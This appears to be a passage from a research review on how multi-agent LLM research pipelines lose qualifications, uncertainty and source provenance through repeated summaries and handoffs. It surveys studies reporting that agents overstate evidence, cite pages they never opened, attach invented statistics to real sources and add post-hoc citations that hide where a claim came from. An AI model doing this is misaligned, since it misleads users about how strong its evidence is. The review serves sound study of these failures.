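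The reader of a summary can add to the problem. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate how widely various findings applied and how credible they were. Laypeople rated unquantified claims such as "statins reduce the risk" as broader and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. If a lead call treats reports the same way, the relapse finding gets broader when the worker writes it and again when the lead reads it. But the study used a questionnaire and did not test what the models would do with such a claim in a longer task.

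### Current research agents

The models Peters and Chin-Yee tested are all old now. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven research systems, including ones built on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. They call a claim *smoothed* if some of the evidence it draws on supports it, but it is stronger or broader than that evidence as a whole warrants.

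Their method takes each main conclusion in a report and searches the cited documents twice, once for evidence in its favor and once for anything that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then scores the conclusion from 1 (not smoothed) to 5. The researchers treat 3 or more as materially misleading. On ResearcherBench, the largest of their four sets of questions, the share of conclusions at that level was:

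| System | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

A person who scored a sample of 73 conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so the true rates may be a good deal lower. Severe cases were rare except with Gemini and the two open systems, but newer models clearly still have the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to prefer Claude for scientific summaries does not hold here, at least on this measure.

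Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when the agent was asked which of two approaches was more promising. Such a question calls for a choice, and the agent drops qualifications to justify its choice. The clinic's question has the same form.

### Confidence laundering

In the cases so far, the lost qualification was in text the model had read, but the worker's own doubt may not be written anywhere. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that many systems lose this doubt automatically because the next step accepts only one answer.

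Suppose the relapse worker has to name the single most relevant of three trials. In one run, it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%. In another, it gives them 36%, 34% and 30%. It names the first trial both times. (Shi and colleagues use these numbers for a choice between search queries.) In general terms:

1. Before it commits itself, the model has a probability distribution π over possible outputs.
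2. The interface accepts a single output, *y* = Φ(π), such as the most probable one.
3. Different distributions can lead to the same output, so Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂) even though π₁ and π₂ differ.
4. Any estimate of reliability *g*(*y*) that a later call makes from the output alone is therefore the same in both cases.
5. A complete, well-formed output looks dependable, so the later call trusts it too much.

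They call the result *confidence laundering* and use the entropy of π as a rough measure of what the interface discards. The entropy is about 0.3 bits for the confident choice and 1.6 bits for the near-tie, almost the maximum for three options.

Steps 2 to 4 are hard to dispute, but the word "alone" in step 4 matters a great deal, because the doubt is unrecoverable only if the system discards everything except the answer. A lead call that can also see the three trials might identify them as equally relevant. A system that has kept the worker's context can run the same call again, say twenty times, and count how often it names each trial. Shi and colleagues measured uncertainty in much this way in their experiment.

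Step 5 is an empirical claim. In support of it, Shi and colleagues report that several models were less overconfident when an uncertainty signal came with the output. This shows that the signal is useful, but not that a tidy format causes the overconfidence when the signal is missing.

### Whether free-text reports escape

A worker that writes in prose can note that the choice of trial was nearly a toss-up, so a near-tie and a confident choice don't have to produce the same report, though the worker may still fail to convey the difference.

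Shi and colleagues had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer questions using web search. They tested how well a second component could identify the questions on which the model's answers varied from run to run. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the component scored 0.62 from the answer alone, 0.67 with a numerical uncertainty score, and 0.79 with a description in words. It scored 0.87 with the model's internal state, which ordinary reports can't include. The description in words therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement that the internal state did, though this result comes from one very small model.

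Hedges are useful to a reader only if the model uses them consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. It estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and checking how many contradicted the sentence, then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given phrase, such as "I think". This method allows "perhaps" to mean something different for each model, as long as each model uses it consistently.

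The models didn't stick to it very well. GPT-5's averages from one part of a question set predicted its confidence in the rest with a typical error of 0.11, but on a different set the error was 0.26. Different phrases also stood for similar levels of confidence. For most models, the order of the phrases seemed stable from one set to the next largely because sentences with no hedge ranked consistently. Without those sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A lead call can therefore get some information from whether the relapse worker hedged, but not much from whether it used "probably" or "possibly".

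A worker might also fail to grade the evidence in the first place. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) gave 22 open models short clinical claims and asked how strong the evidence was for each. The models' stated grades were no better than chance, but a simple statistical model could partly predict the official grade from their internal activity (a median of 0.72 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale). This signal came largely from the wording of the claims and did not transfer to new topics, so it doesn't establish that the models had assessed the evidence internally. The models were also given only the claims and not the studies behind them, whereas the relapse worker is given the trial itself.

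### Never written, or written and removed

A qualification may be missing from the final answer because a later call deleted it or because the worker never wrote it down. Comparing successive texts can reveal only deletions, not a doubt that was never in any of the texts or a limitation on a page that nobody opened.

Models often cite documents they haven't opened. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, too short to include most of a study's limitations. To test whether the problem was in the reading or the writing, Singha Roy and colleagues had both models write their reports again with the full text of the cited documents, with instructions to match each claim to the evidence, or with both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

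| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| With instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| With full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| With both | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Unread pages were only part of the problem. Given the full documents without instructions, the models still left out many limitations that were now in their contexts. Instructions alone also had a limited effect, presumably because a model can't report a limitation that isn't in its context.

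The same ambiguity arises when the lead call passes instructions to a worker. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents build other AI applications, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4.8 delegated the code for a program that reviews contracts. The lead had been told that uploaded files arrive in a field named "file_data", but it told the worker that there might be files without naming the field. The worker's code looked for "content", "data" and "b64", so the finished program never read the contract.

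*AppSci-Bench* classes this as a hand-off loss because the lead had the name and did not pass it on. It would be an elicitation gap if the lead had never obtained the name, and an implementation error if the worker had received the name but used the wrong one. The program would fail the same way in all three cases, so the records of both agents are needed to tell which one occurred.

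## What repeated handoffs lose

Suppose the clinic's question goes through a chain of calls. The relapse call reports that drug B cuts relapse by 8 percentage points, and the side-effects call then has to write a report covering both topics. If it works from that sentence, it produces a summary of a summary. Giving it the relapse call's full record lets it summarize the trial directly, in a report that can be just as short. With this design, every report summarizes the trial directly, however many calls the chain has.

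Long-running agents usually follow the first design, because each compaction after the initial one summarizes the previous summary along with the newer work. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) finds that most of the popular agents use summaries this way. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, displays a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

### An experiment with hidden rules

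A chain of agents could do worse than a single agent because each new agent missed the earlier work, the reports are too short, or each report builds on the last. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated these causes using 56 small text-based worlds whose rules the player has to discover.

In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, but not the rules. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the player has made one further move first. If the player takes more than three moves, everything stops. The player wins by completing the operation four times.

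Each attempt is a *life*, which scores from 0 to 5 marks depending on how far the player gets. The rules stay the same in every life, but the starting layout changes, so a memorized sequence of moves is nearly useless. Models that were given the rules in 300 characters averaged at least 4.6 marks, so a model's own 300-character note could in principle have held everything the next player needed.

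Liu compared four ways of playing eight lives:

- **Relay (*R*).** Eight agents play one life each. Each receives only a 300-character note from the previous agent, and writes the next note from that note and its own life.
- **Compaction relay (*C*).** The players again receive only a 300-character note, but the agent writing a note can also read the record of every earlier life.
- **Record relay (*F*).** Eight agents play one life each and receive the full record of all earlier lives. Nobody writes notes.
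- **Memory (*M*).** One agent plays all eight lives in a single context.

The name "compaction relay" is confusing because compaction in most agents works more like the plain relay. The record contains screens and actions but not the agents' reasoning.

Each letter also stands for the average score over lives 5 to 8. The total loss from handing over notes is *M* − *R*, and it splits into three parts:

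*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*).

This is true of any four numbers, since *F* and *C* cancel out. It is useful here because each bracket compares two designs that differ in one respect. *M* − *F* is the loss from changing the agent, since both designs supply the whole history. *F* − *C* is the loss from compressing that history once into 300 characters. *C* − *R* is the loss from writing each note from the previous note instead of from the record.

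All six models did worse in the plain relay than with a full history. In the table, the share lost is that loss divided by the single agent's gain over a player with no information.

| Model | No information | Relay | Memory | Share of the gain lost | Lives one agent needed to match the relay's eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% | 4.0 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% | 4.1 |
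| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% | 3.9 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% | 2.5 |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% | 3.9 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% | 3.0 |

Eight generations of note-writers got about as far as one agent did in two and a half to four lives. The relay learned more slowly, but it kept improving until the end.

### How much comes from summarizing summaries

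Liu ran all four designs with three models, testing each model on the ten worlds where its loss was largest. The numbers are marks per life.

| Model | Total loss | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Changing the agent did little or no harm, and fresh agents running gpt-6-astra did slightly better than the one that had played all the lives. Writing each note from the full record recovered 82% of the loss for gpt-6-astra and 70% for gpt-6.1-sol, but only 40% for gpt-5.6-terra, perhaps because a weaker model is also worse at summarizing a long record.

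These percentages probably overstate the remedy's benefit. Liu chose the worlds by the size of the loss, measured on three relays per world, so some were probably selected because those relays went badly by chance. New runs on those worlds would tend to score higher even if the design were no better. The 82% is also inflated because the negative first term reduces the total. If only the two compression losses are counted, repeated compression accounts for 60%.

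The result for gpt-6.1-sol avoids the selection because it covers all 56 worlds. Reading the full record raised the model's score from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost, or about 60%. The 95% interval for the 0.39 runs from 0.15 to 0.64, so a benefit is fairly certain, but its size is not. On the 29 worlds where Liu tested gpt-6-astra, reading the full record recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 marks lost.

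### Longer notes and better instructions

Giving the writer the record takes a lot of compute, because the record has to be processed every time. A developer might instead allow longer notes or ask for better ones. Liu tried both with gpt-6.1-sol on the model's ten worst worlds, where the single agent with a full history scored 4.24.

| What the writer had and was asked for | 300 characters | 600 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
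|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous note and own life, plain request | 1.65 | 2.48 | 3.83 | 3.65 |
| The same, asked to revise the previous note | 1.98 | | | |
| The same, asked for a ledger of what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 1.57 | 1.95 | | |
| The same, asked to mark what was verified and record what it could not explain | | | 3.49 | |
| Full record, plain request | 3.47 | | 3.47 | |

Longer notes helped a great deal, up to 1,500 characters. At that length, an ordinary note did about as well as a 300-character note written from the record, and the same was roughly true for the other two models. Liu suggests that a longer note partly replaces the record because it has room for raw observations along with the conclusions.

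The instructions had much less effect. Asking for a ledger lowered the scores slightly, and asking for a revision raised them by a third of a mark. Asking the model to mark what was verified, the closest of these to asking for qualifications, didn't help. But the reported test used 1,500 characters, where the plain request already scored close to the single agent, so the instructions had little room to improve the scores.

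### Observations that nobody has understood yet

When a gpt-6.1-sol note stated a fact correctly, the next note in the chain did too in 89% of cases. A larger problem than the facts lost at each handoff was that facts missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time.

Liu's explanation is that an agent "cannot hand over what it has not yet understood". Suppose one player sees a dim lamp while a dial is at 2, and the operation fails. The next player sees a bright lamp with the dial at 3, and it fails again. Someone who had both observations might work out what the lamps mean. But the first player has no reason to think the lamp mattered and leaves it out of the note, so no later player can compare the two.

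The results fit this explanation well. In the 13 worlds that gpt-6.1-sol could solve alone within two lives, the relay lost only 0.03 marks. It lost 0.62 in worlds that took three or four lives, and 1.01 in worlds that took longer or that the model never solved. In 12 worlds, including the ten worst, notes written from the full record had 47% of the facts right, compared with 24% for ordinary notes.

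This also makes "repeated compression" a slightly misleading name for *C* − *R*. A writer with the record avoids the errors in earlier notes, but also sees several lives side by side for the first time. The experiment doesn't separate these two benefits, and the second may well be larger.

### Whether caveats behave the same way

Liu did not test caveats. The players had to infer rules from experience, whereas the age limit is written explicitly in the relapse trial's report. Still, the explanation should also apply to a caveat whose importance becomes clear only later. In an invented extension of the clinic example, the trial report lists dizziness in six people on B. The relapse call omits this because it has no bearing on relapse. The side-effects call then finds a small study in which two older patients on B fell, and attributes the falls to chance. A call with both observations would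 have reason to warn a clinic whose patients are mostly over 75.

The explanation fits less well when the writer can see that a phrase is a caveat, because a model presumably needs no further evidence to recognize that "may" expresses doubt. Studies that pass on existing text suggest that written caveats don't last as well as the facts in Liu's notes, so a "may" that a worker includes once may not survive several handoffs.

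Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, instructing each call to share the important parts with the next agent. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details they tracked survived, and nearly all of the loss came in the first 20 handoffs. The name of the city survived in every chain. Hedged statements, such as the budget being "likely to increase", had a half-life of one handoff, though the article contained only two of them.

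Conflicting views were also lost. When the source presented three perspectives on data privacy, the final texts included fewer than one of them on average, and only 59% still mentioned that the choice involved trade-offs. Yet readers rated texts from the ends of the chains as more credible and polished than the originals.

Repeated summarization can also lose an agent's instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the agents were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist. Part of this increase may be due to differences between models, because those that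 summarized most often supplied most of the late summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out only 0.51.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The next summary omitted 6.2% of users' feature requests but 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. An age limit resembles an instruction to leave something alone, because the receiving call can continue its work without it.

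Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, hid 20 project constraints in a long conversation, such as a limit of 7 retries instead of the usual 3. After one round of summarizing, 91% of the constraints remained, compared with 62% after two rounds and 46% after three. Total compression also rose with each round, from 9 to 17 to 31 times, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of summarizing repeatedly from the effect of compressing more. A single summary as short as the third one might have lost just as much. Liu's design avoids this problem by keeping the length fixed.

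Keeping the record available is not enough. Salle and colleagues saved the whole context to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This did not improve task scores for any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on a test of reproducing research papers. Their agents had to decide to open the file, whereas Liu put the record directly into the writer's context. The scores also measured whether the agents got the work done, not whether they still had the rules. The agents could mostly continue the work from their own saved files.

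### Telephone games with models and people

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated handoffs in a task that didn't require shortening the text. Small models translated English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times, and a larger model checked how many of the original's factual claims the result still supported. Factual accuracy fell least with French, German and Dutch, and most with Thai. In one Thai chain, the original news item was about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs wrote off a passing car. By the tenth round trip, the fined party had become a bus, and by the hundredth, the story was about a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after an explosion.

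Rephrasing in English also distorted the documents, which lost facts more steadily and were still losing them after 100 rounds. Two models together did worse than either alone when translating through French, but better than the weaker model alone when translating through Thai.

Lowering the temperature, which makes the output less random, reduced the distortion, as did a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or change any details. At temperatures close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two round trips and then held steady, probably because a nearly deterministic model that reproduces its input once will keep doing so.

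Stricter instructions worked here because a translator has everything it needs in its context and only has to leave it intact. They did little for Liu, whose writers were missing observations from earlier lives that an instruction could not supply. For the clinic, this suggests that a strict prompt might protect an age limit already in the report but would not restore one that an earlier call left out. The evidence for the protective effect is modest, since Mohamed and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured facts in general.

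People distort messages in chains too. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019), online workers shortened 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the chains, the first person cut an abstract of about 2,000 characters to 1,000, the next cut that version to 500, and so on down to 64. In the control group, each person shortened the original abstract directly to one of the same lengths. As in Liu's comparison of *C* and *R*, any difference at a given length comes from summarizing summaries.

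The chains preserved fewer facts than the controls, and the losses were greatest for the studies' outcomes and conclusions. Chain summaries represented the conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than controls of the same length. Details about the participants made up 29% of the facts that survived intact in the shortest chain summaries, against 14% in the controls, while conclusions made up 4%, against 13%. This is surprising, since one would expect people to keep the main message and drop the details.

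Losing a qualification can ruin a conclusion. In one abstract, coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death than people who didn't drink coffee, but a lower risk once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. That qualification was hard to keep as the text got shorter, and one chain ended up contradicting the study.

But a summary is sometimes a better starting point than the original. In Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' study, people who received the best summary from the previous step preserved most kinds of facts as well as the controls or better, except for the conclusion and the general description of the treatment. A clear 500-character summary is much easier to work from than an abstract full of jargon. Chains also tended to lose less in the later steps when the summaries kept more of the original's key terms.

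Chains of people sometimes do well. Liu modeled the relay on an experiment by Tessler and colleagues (2021), in which eight people played an unfamiliar video game one after another, with two lives each, and left a message for the next player. These chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, because Liu's players faced a new layout each time and many of the rules took more than one life to work out.

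### Why multiplying accuracies is misleading

A popular argument is that losses compound with each handoff. If each handoff keeps a finding intact 95% of the time, ten handoffs keep it intact about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) makes this argument for agents in general, calculating that a model that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 90.4% of ten-step tasks and 36.6% of hundred-step tasks.

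The calculation depends on two assumptions, which *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) spells out. Steps must fail independently of one another, and the final answer must be right only when every step is right. Without independence, the correct rule is to multiply conditional probabilities:

P(all steps right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right | step 1 right) × …

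Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did, which can be very different from the step's average accuracy. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that errors in real agent runs are linked across steps.

Suppose 1,000 findings pass through ten handoffs and each handoff mishandles 50 of them. If the errors are independent, about 599 findings come through intact. If every handoff mishandles a different 50, 500 do. If all ten mishandle the same 50, 950 do. An accuracy of 95% per handoff can therefore leave anywhere from 50% to 95% of the findings intact. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) reasonably calls the formula an intuition pump for compounding risk, not a precise bound.

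Real chains seem closer to the case in which the same items are always at risk. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains lost about two-thirds of the tracked details in the first 20 handoffs. At that rate, 100 handoffs would have reduced the 26 details to about 0.1, but 8.8 remained. A city's name outlasted every other detail, while a hedge was often gone after one step, and an average survival rate doesn't show that difference. For the clinic, the rate for age limits matters much more than the average.

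Multiplying survival rates also ignores corrections by later agents. In Liu's relay, gpt-6.1-sol's notes stated 30% of the facts correctly after the first life. With an 89% survival rate per handoff, that would fall to 19% by the fifth note. But each new note also supplied 14% of the missing facts, which raises the prediction to 48%, close to the measured 50%. The agents could recover facts because each one played the game itself. A cost call that receives only a report about relapse has no comparable way to rediscover the trial's age limit.

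Even when the evidence is available, agents often fail to use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude analyze 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the run contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents correct their errors.

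Handoffs can also introduce errors that no earlier text contained. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, checked repeated summaries for decisions and planned steps that had no source in the tools' output or the previous summary. Only 20.5% of these unsupported entries reappeared in the next summary, but each summary still contained about four because the model kept writing new ones. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary mentioned only sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found. After three summaries, 5.3% of the unsupported entries remained, compared with the 0.9% expected if each entry had an independent 20.5% chance of surviving each summary.

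A long chain can be extremely reliable with enough correction. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that completed a task of that length without a mistake. Under the multiplication argument, a model that gets 99.9999% of steps right would finish such a task without a mistake only 37% of the time. The system broke the task into the smallest possible steps and caught errors, partly by treating a badly formatted reply as a sign that the reasoning behind it was also wrong. That check would not help the clinic, because "Drug B cuts relapse by 8 percentage points" is well formatted.

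## Keeping track of sources when the answers are combined

A lead call that reads "Drug B cuts relapse by 8 percentage points" could check the sentence if it came with a link to the trial. The link would supply part of the claim's *provenance*, meaning where the claim came from and how it reached the present text. Readers usually have to judge provenance from the citations in the final answer. For any citation, they can ask three questions:

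- Does the cited source exist?
- Does it support the sentence?
- Did the claim in fact come from it?

### Existence, support and origin

A program can answer the first question fairly well. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents had cited. Depending on the system, 3 to 13% of the addresses led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, so they had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7% for two deep research agents together and 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. Most of that gap comes from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%, while OpenAI's had 3.5%. When three models could call a link-checking program as they worked, dead links fell below 1% of their citations.

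Someone has to read the source to answer the second question. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) found that 2.94% of statements from one LangChain agent and 6.87% from Qwen-3-max Deep Research flatly contradicted their own references. More often, a source covers only part of the sentence that cites it.

The third question is the hardest, because a citation can pass the first two tests and still misstate where a claim came from. Suppose the clinic's lead call writes, "Drug B causes fewer headaches than drug A." No worker reported this; the model learned it in training from the maker's advertising. A citation step then searches for a source and attaches an independent review that agrees. The review exists and supports the sentence, but citing it hides that the claim came from advertising.

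Anthropic's citation agent, which adds references to a finished text, can establish that a source supports a sentence but not that the sentence came from it. The origin matters even when the sentence is well supported, because the citation step looks for a text that agrees with the sentence, not for a review that disagrees. The reader will assume that the system weighed the evidence before reaching the conclusion.

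*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this *post-rationalization*. The researchers tested for it by adding statements that a model had made and cited to unrelated documents, then having the model answer again. It cited the unrelated documents in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The researchers took these citations as signs of post-rationalization, but the model may have read the planted statement and used it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added a control and found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. It also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. None was more faithful than the model it started from, and one was slightly less faithful.

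A more direct way to test whether an answer depends on its source is to remove the source and ask again. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) did this in *MuninAI* with a research assistant that answers from a laboratory's own collection of papers. Of the questions it had answered correctly before, the assistant declined about nine in ten with two of the underlying models and eight in ten with the third. Most of the original answers therefore depended on the paper that was removed. The rest may have come from training or from another paper.

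### Which stage introduces the errors

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced citation errors through the three highest-ranked open-source research systems on a public leaderboard: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. All three have searchers that condense web pages, researchers that write notes from the results, and an orchestrator that produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the report one chapter at a time before the orchestrator edits it.

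Hirsch and colleagues recorded what each agent received and wrote, and compared its sentences only with its own input. Under this rule, an agent that accurately repeats a false note has made no mistake, because the mistake belongs to the agent that wrote the note. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, checked for four kinds of error in this order and stopped at the first one it found:

1. **Hallucination:** the input does not fully support the sentence.
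2. **Reliance on uncited input:** the input supports the sentence, but a necessary part of it had no citation.
3. **Uncited output:** cited input supports the sentence, but the agent dropped the citation.
4. **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the necessary citations and lost others.

On a sample of 50 sentences, the judge's labels matched those agreed on by human annotators 76% of the time.

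The researchers then traced errors in the final reports on 20 questions back to their source. For each sentence that its citations didn't support, they first checked whether the orchestrator had represented its input correctly. If it had, they checked the agent that had supplied the input, and continued back until they found a mistake or reached the original web page.

| System | Stage | Sampled sentences with a mistake | Share of the final report's errors |
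|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher (summaries) | 0.9% | None |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | None |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher (summaries) | 14.9% | None |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | None |
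| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

The last column probably overstates the orchestrators' responsibility. The search for the source of an error works backward from the end and stops at the first mistake it finds, so a sentence that both the researcher and the orchestrator got wrong counts only against the orchestrator. There may be many such cases, since AI-Q's researchers made mistakes in 70.8% of their sampled sentences. With TrajectoryKit, the search could hardly ever go back further than the orchestrator.

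The searchers did best when they condensed one page at a time. AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 3.8% of the snippets it copied from single pages, but in 62.0% of the sentences it wrote when summarizing several pages together. This suggests that combining sources causes more mistakes than shortening them, although different tools produced the snippets and the summaries.

*Citation recall* is the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. It was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Hallucinations made up about 31% of AI-Q's final errors and 11% of MS-Agent's, and the rest were citation mistakes. They made up 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors, and its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. TrajectoryKit used the small model gpt-oss-20b at every stage, while the other two used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 as orchestrators.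 The model may therefore matter more than the division of labor, but Hirsch and colleagues did not test different models within the same system.

In one AI-Q run, a searcher summarized pages about a new US Space Force office for operations near the Moon. It added a commitment to share tracking data through joint databases, which none of the pages mentioned. The researcher repeated the claim with links to the articles, and the orchestrator put it in the final report with three links. Both later agents reported their input accurately. The links lead to real articles on the right subject, so a reader has to read all three to discover that the claim isn't there.

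Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets from the cited pages in place of the researchers' notes, which removes one round of rewriting. The other instructed the orchestrator, "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the snippets and to 69.6% with the instruction, and the quality of the reports hardly changed. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so it is far from certain that either change improves recall.

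*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) classified errors by type instead of by stage. GPT-5 judged 100 reports from each of two systems, and one report could have several errors.

| Error | Open Deep Research (GPT-5) | Step Deep Research (Step-3.5-Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a contradiction or relied too heavily on one source | 10 | 23 |
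| Made claims that the retrieved evidence did not support | 25 | 80 |
| Drifted from the user's request | 51 | 7 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

Here too, unsupported claims were the main problem in one system and a lesser one in the other. The systems differ in both model and design, so we can't tell from these numbers which of the two caused the difference.

### Evidence notes with identifiers

In MS-Agent, findings go into *evidence notes*. Each note has a short identifier such as 02e74b, a summary, a place for contradicting evidence, and a list of source addresses graded by quality. Later agents cite the identifier, and the orchestrator is supposed to replace it with the addresses before the report reaches the user. In principle, this keeps each claim linked to its sources however often the agents reword it.

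Nobody has run MS-Agent with and without the notes to test whether they help. MS-Agent's citation recall was about half that of AI-Q, which uses ordinary numbered references, but the two systems also differ in their models, search tools and agents. Some final reports still contained note identifiers where the source addresses should have been. Hirsch and colleagues discarded these identifiers because a reader can't follow them, so part of the low score reflects a failure to convert them. The system's files still link those identifiers to their sources, so a program could probably restore the addresses.

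### A proposal for auditing each claim

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that research agents should make every important claim easy to audit. Their principle is that checking a claim should take much less effort than producing it. They propose four measures:

- **Provenance coverage:** the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- **Provenance soundness:** the share of citations whose source really implies the claim.
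- **Contradiction transparency:** the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- **Audit effort:** the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

W3C PROV, the existing web standard for provenance, records which people, programs and files produced a result. Rasheed and colleagues think this is not enough, because a log can show that an agent opened a trial without showing which sentence of the trial supports which claim. They want the agent to build a graph as it works, in which links labeled "supports" or "contradicts" connect sources, reasoning steps and claims.

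This is a proposal, and its worked example illustrates the measures but doesn't test whether such a graph improves reports. The graph could also contain post-rationalization, because a model that writes the reasoning steps itself can invent a plausible path from source to claim, just as it can attach a plausible citation. It would be harder to invent links that the software records automatically, such as which pages were in a worker's context when it wrote a finding, but these links only show that the worker could have used the page.

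### One trial counted twice

Even when every citation is correct, the synthesis can mistakenly treat two reports of the same evidence as independent. Suppose the clinic's cost worker also reads the relapse trial and reports that B is worth its higher price because patients relapse less often. The lead call now has two reports that B prevents relapse better than A, but both rest on the same 212 people.

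Suppose the claim starts with even odds, 1 to 1, and the trial's result is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, a *likelihood ratio* of 3. Treating the reports as independent multiplies the odds by 3 twice, giving 9 to 1, or 90%. But the trial happened only once, so the correct odds are 3 to 1, or 75%.

The general rule for a claim *H* and two reports *E*₁ and *E*₂ is

odds after both = prior odds × [*P*(*E*₁ | *H*) ÷ *P*(*E*₁ | not *H*)] × [*P*(*E*₂ | *H*, *E*₁) ÷ *P*(*E*₂ | not *H*, *E*₁)].

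The last factor measures how much the second report adds for someone who already has the first. If the second report only repeats the first, it is equally probable whether *H* is true or false, so the factor is 1. If the reports are independent given whether *H* is true, the factor is the second report's own likelihood ratio.

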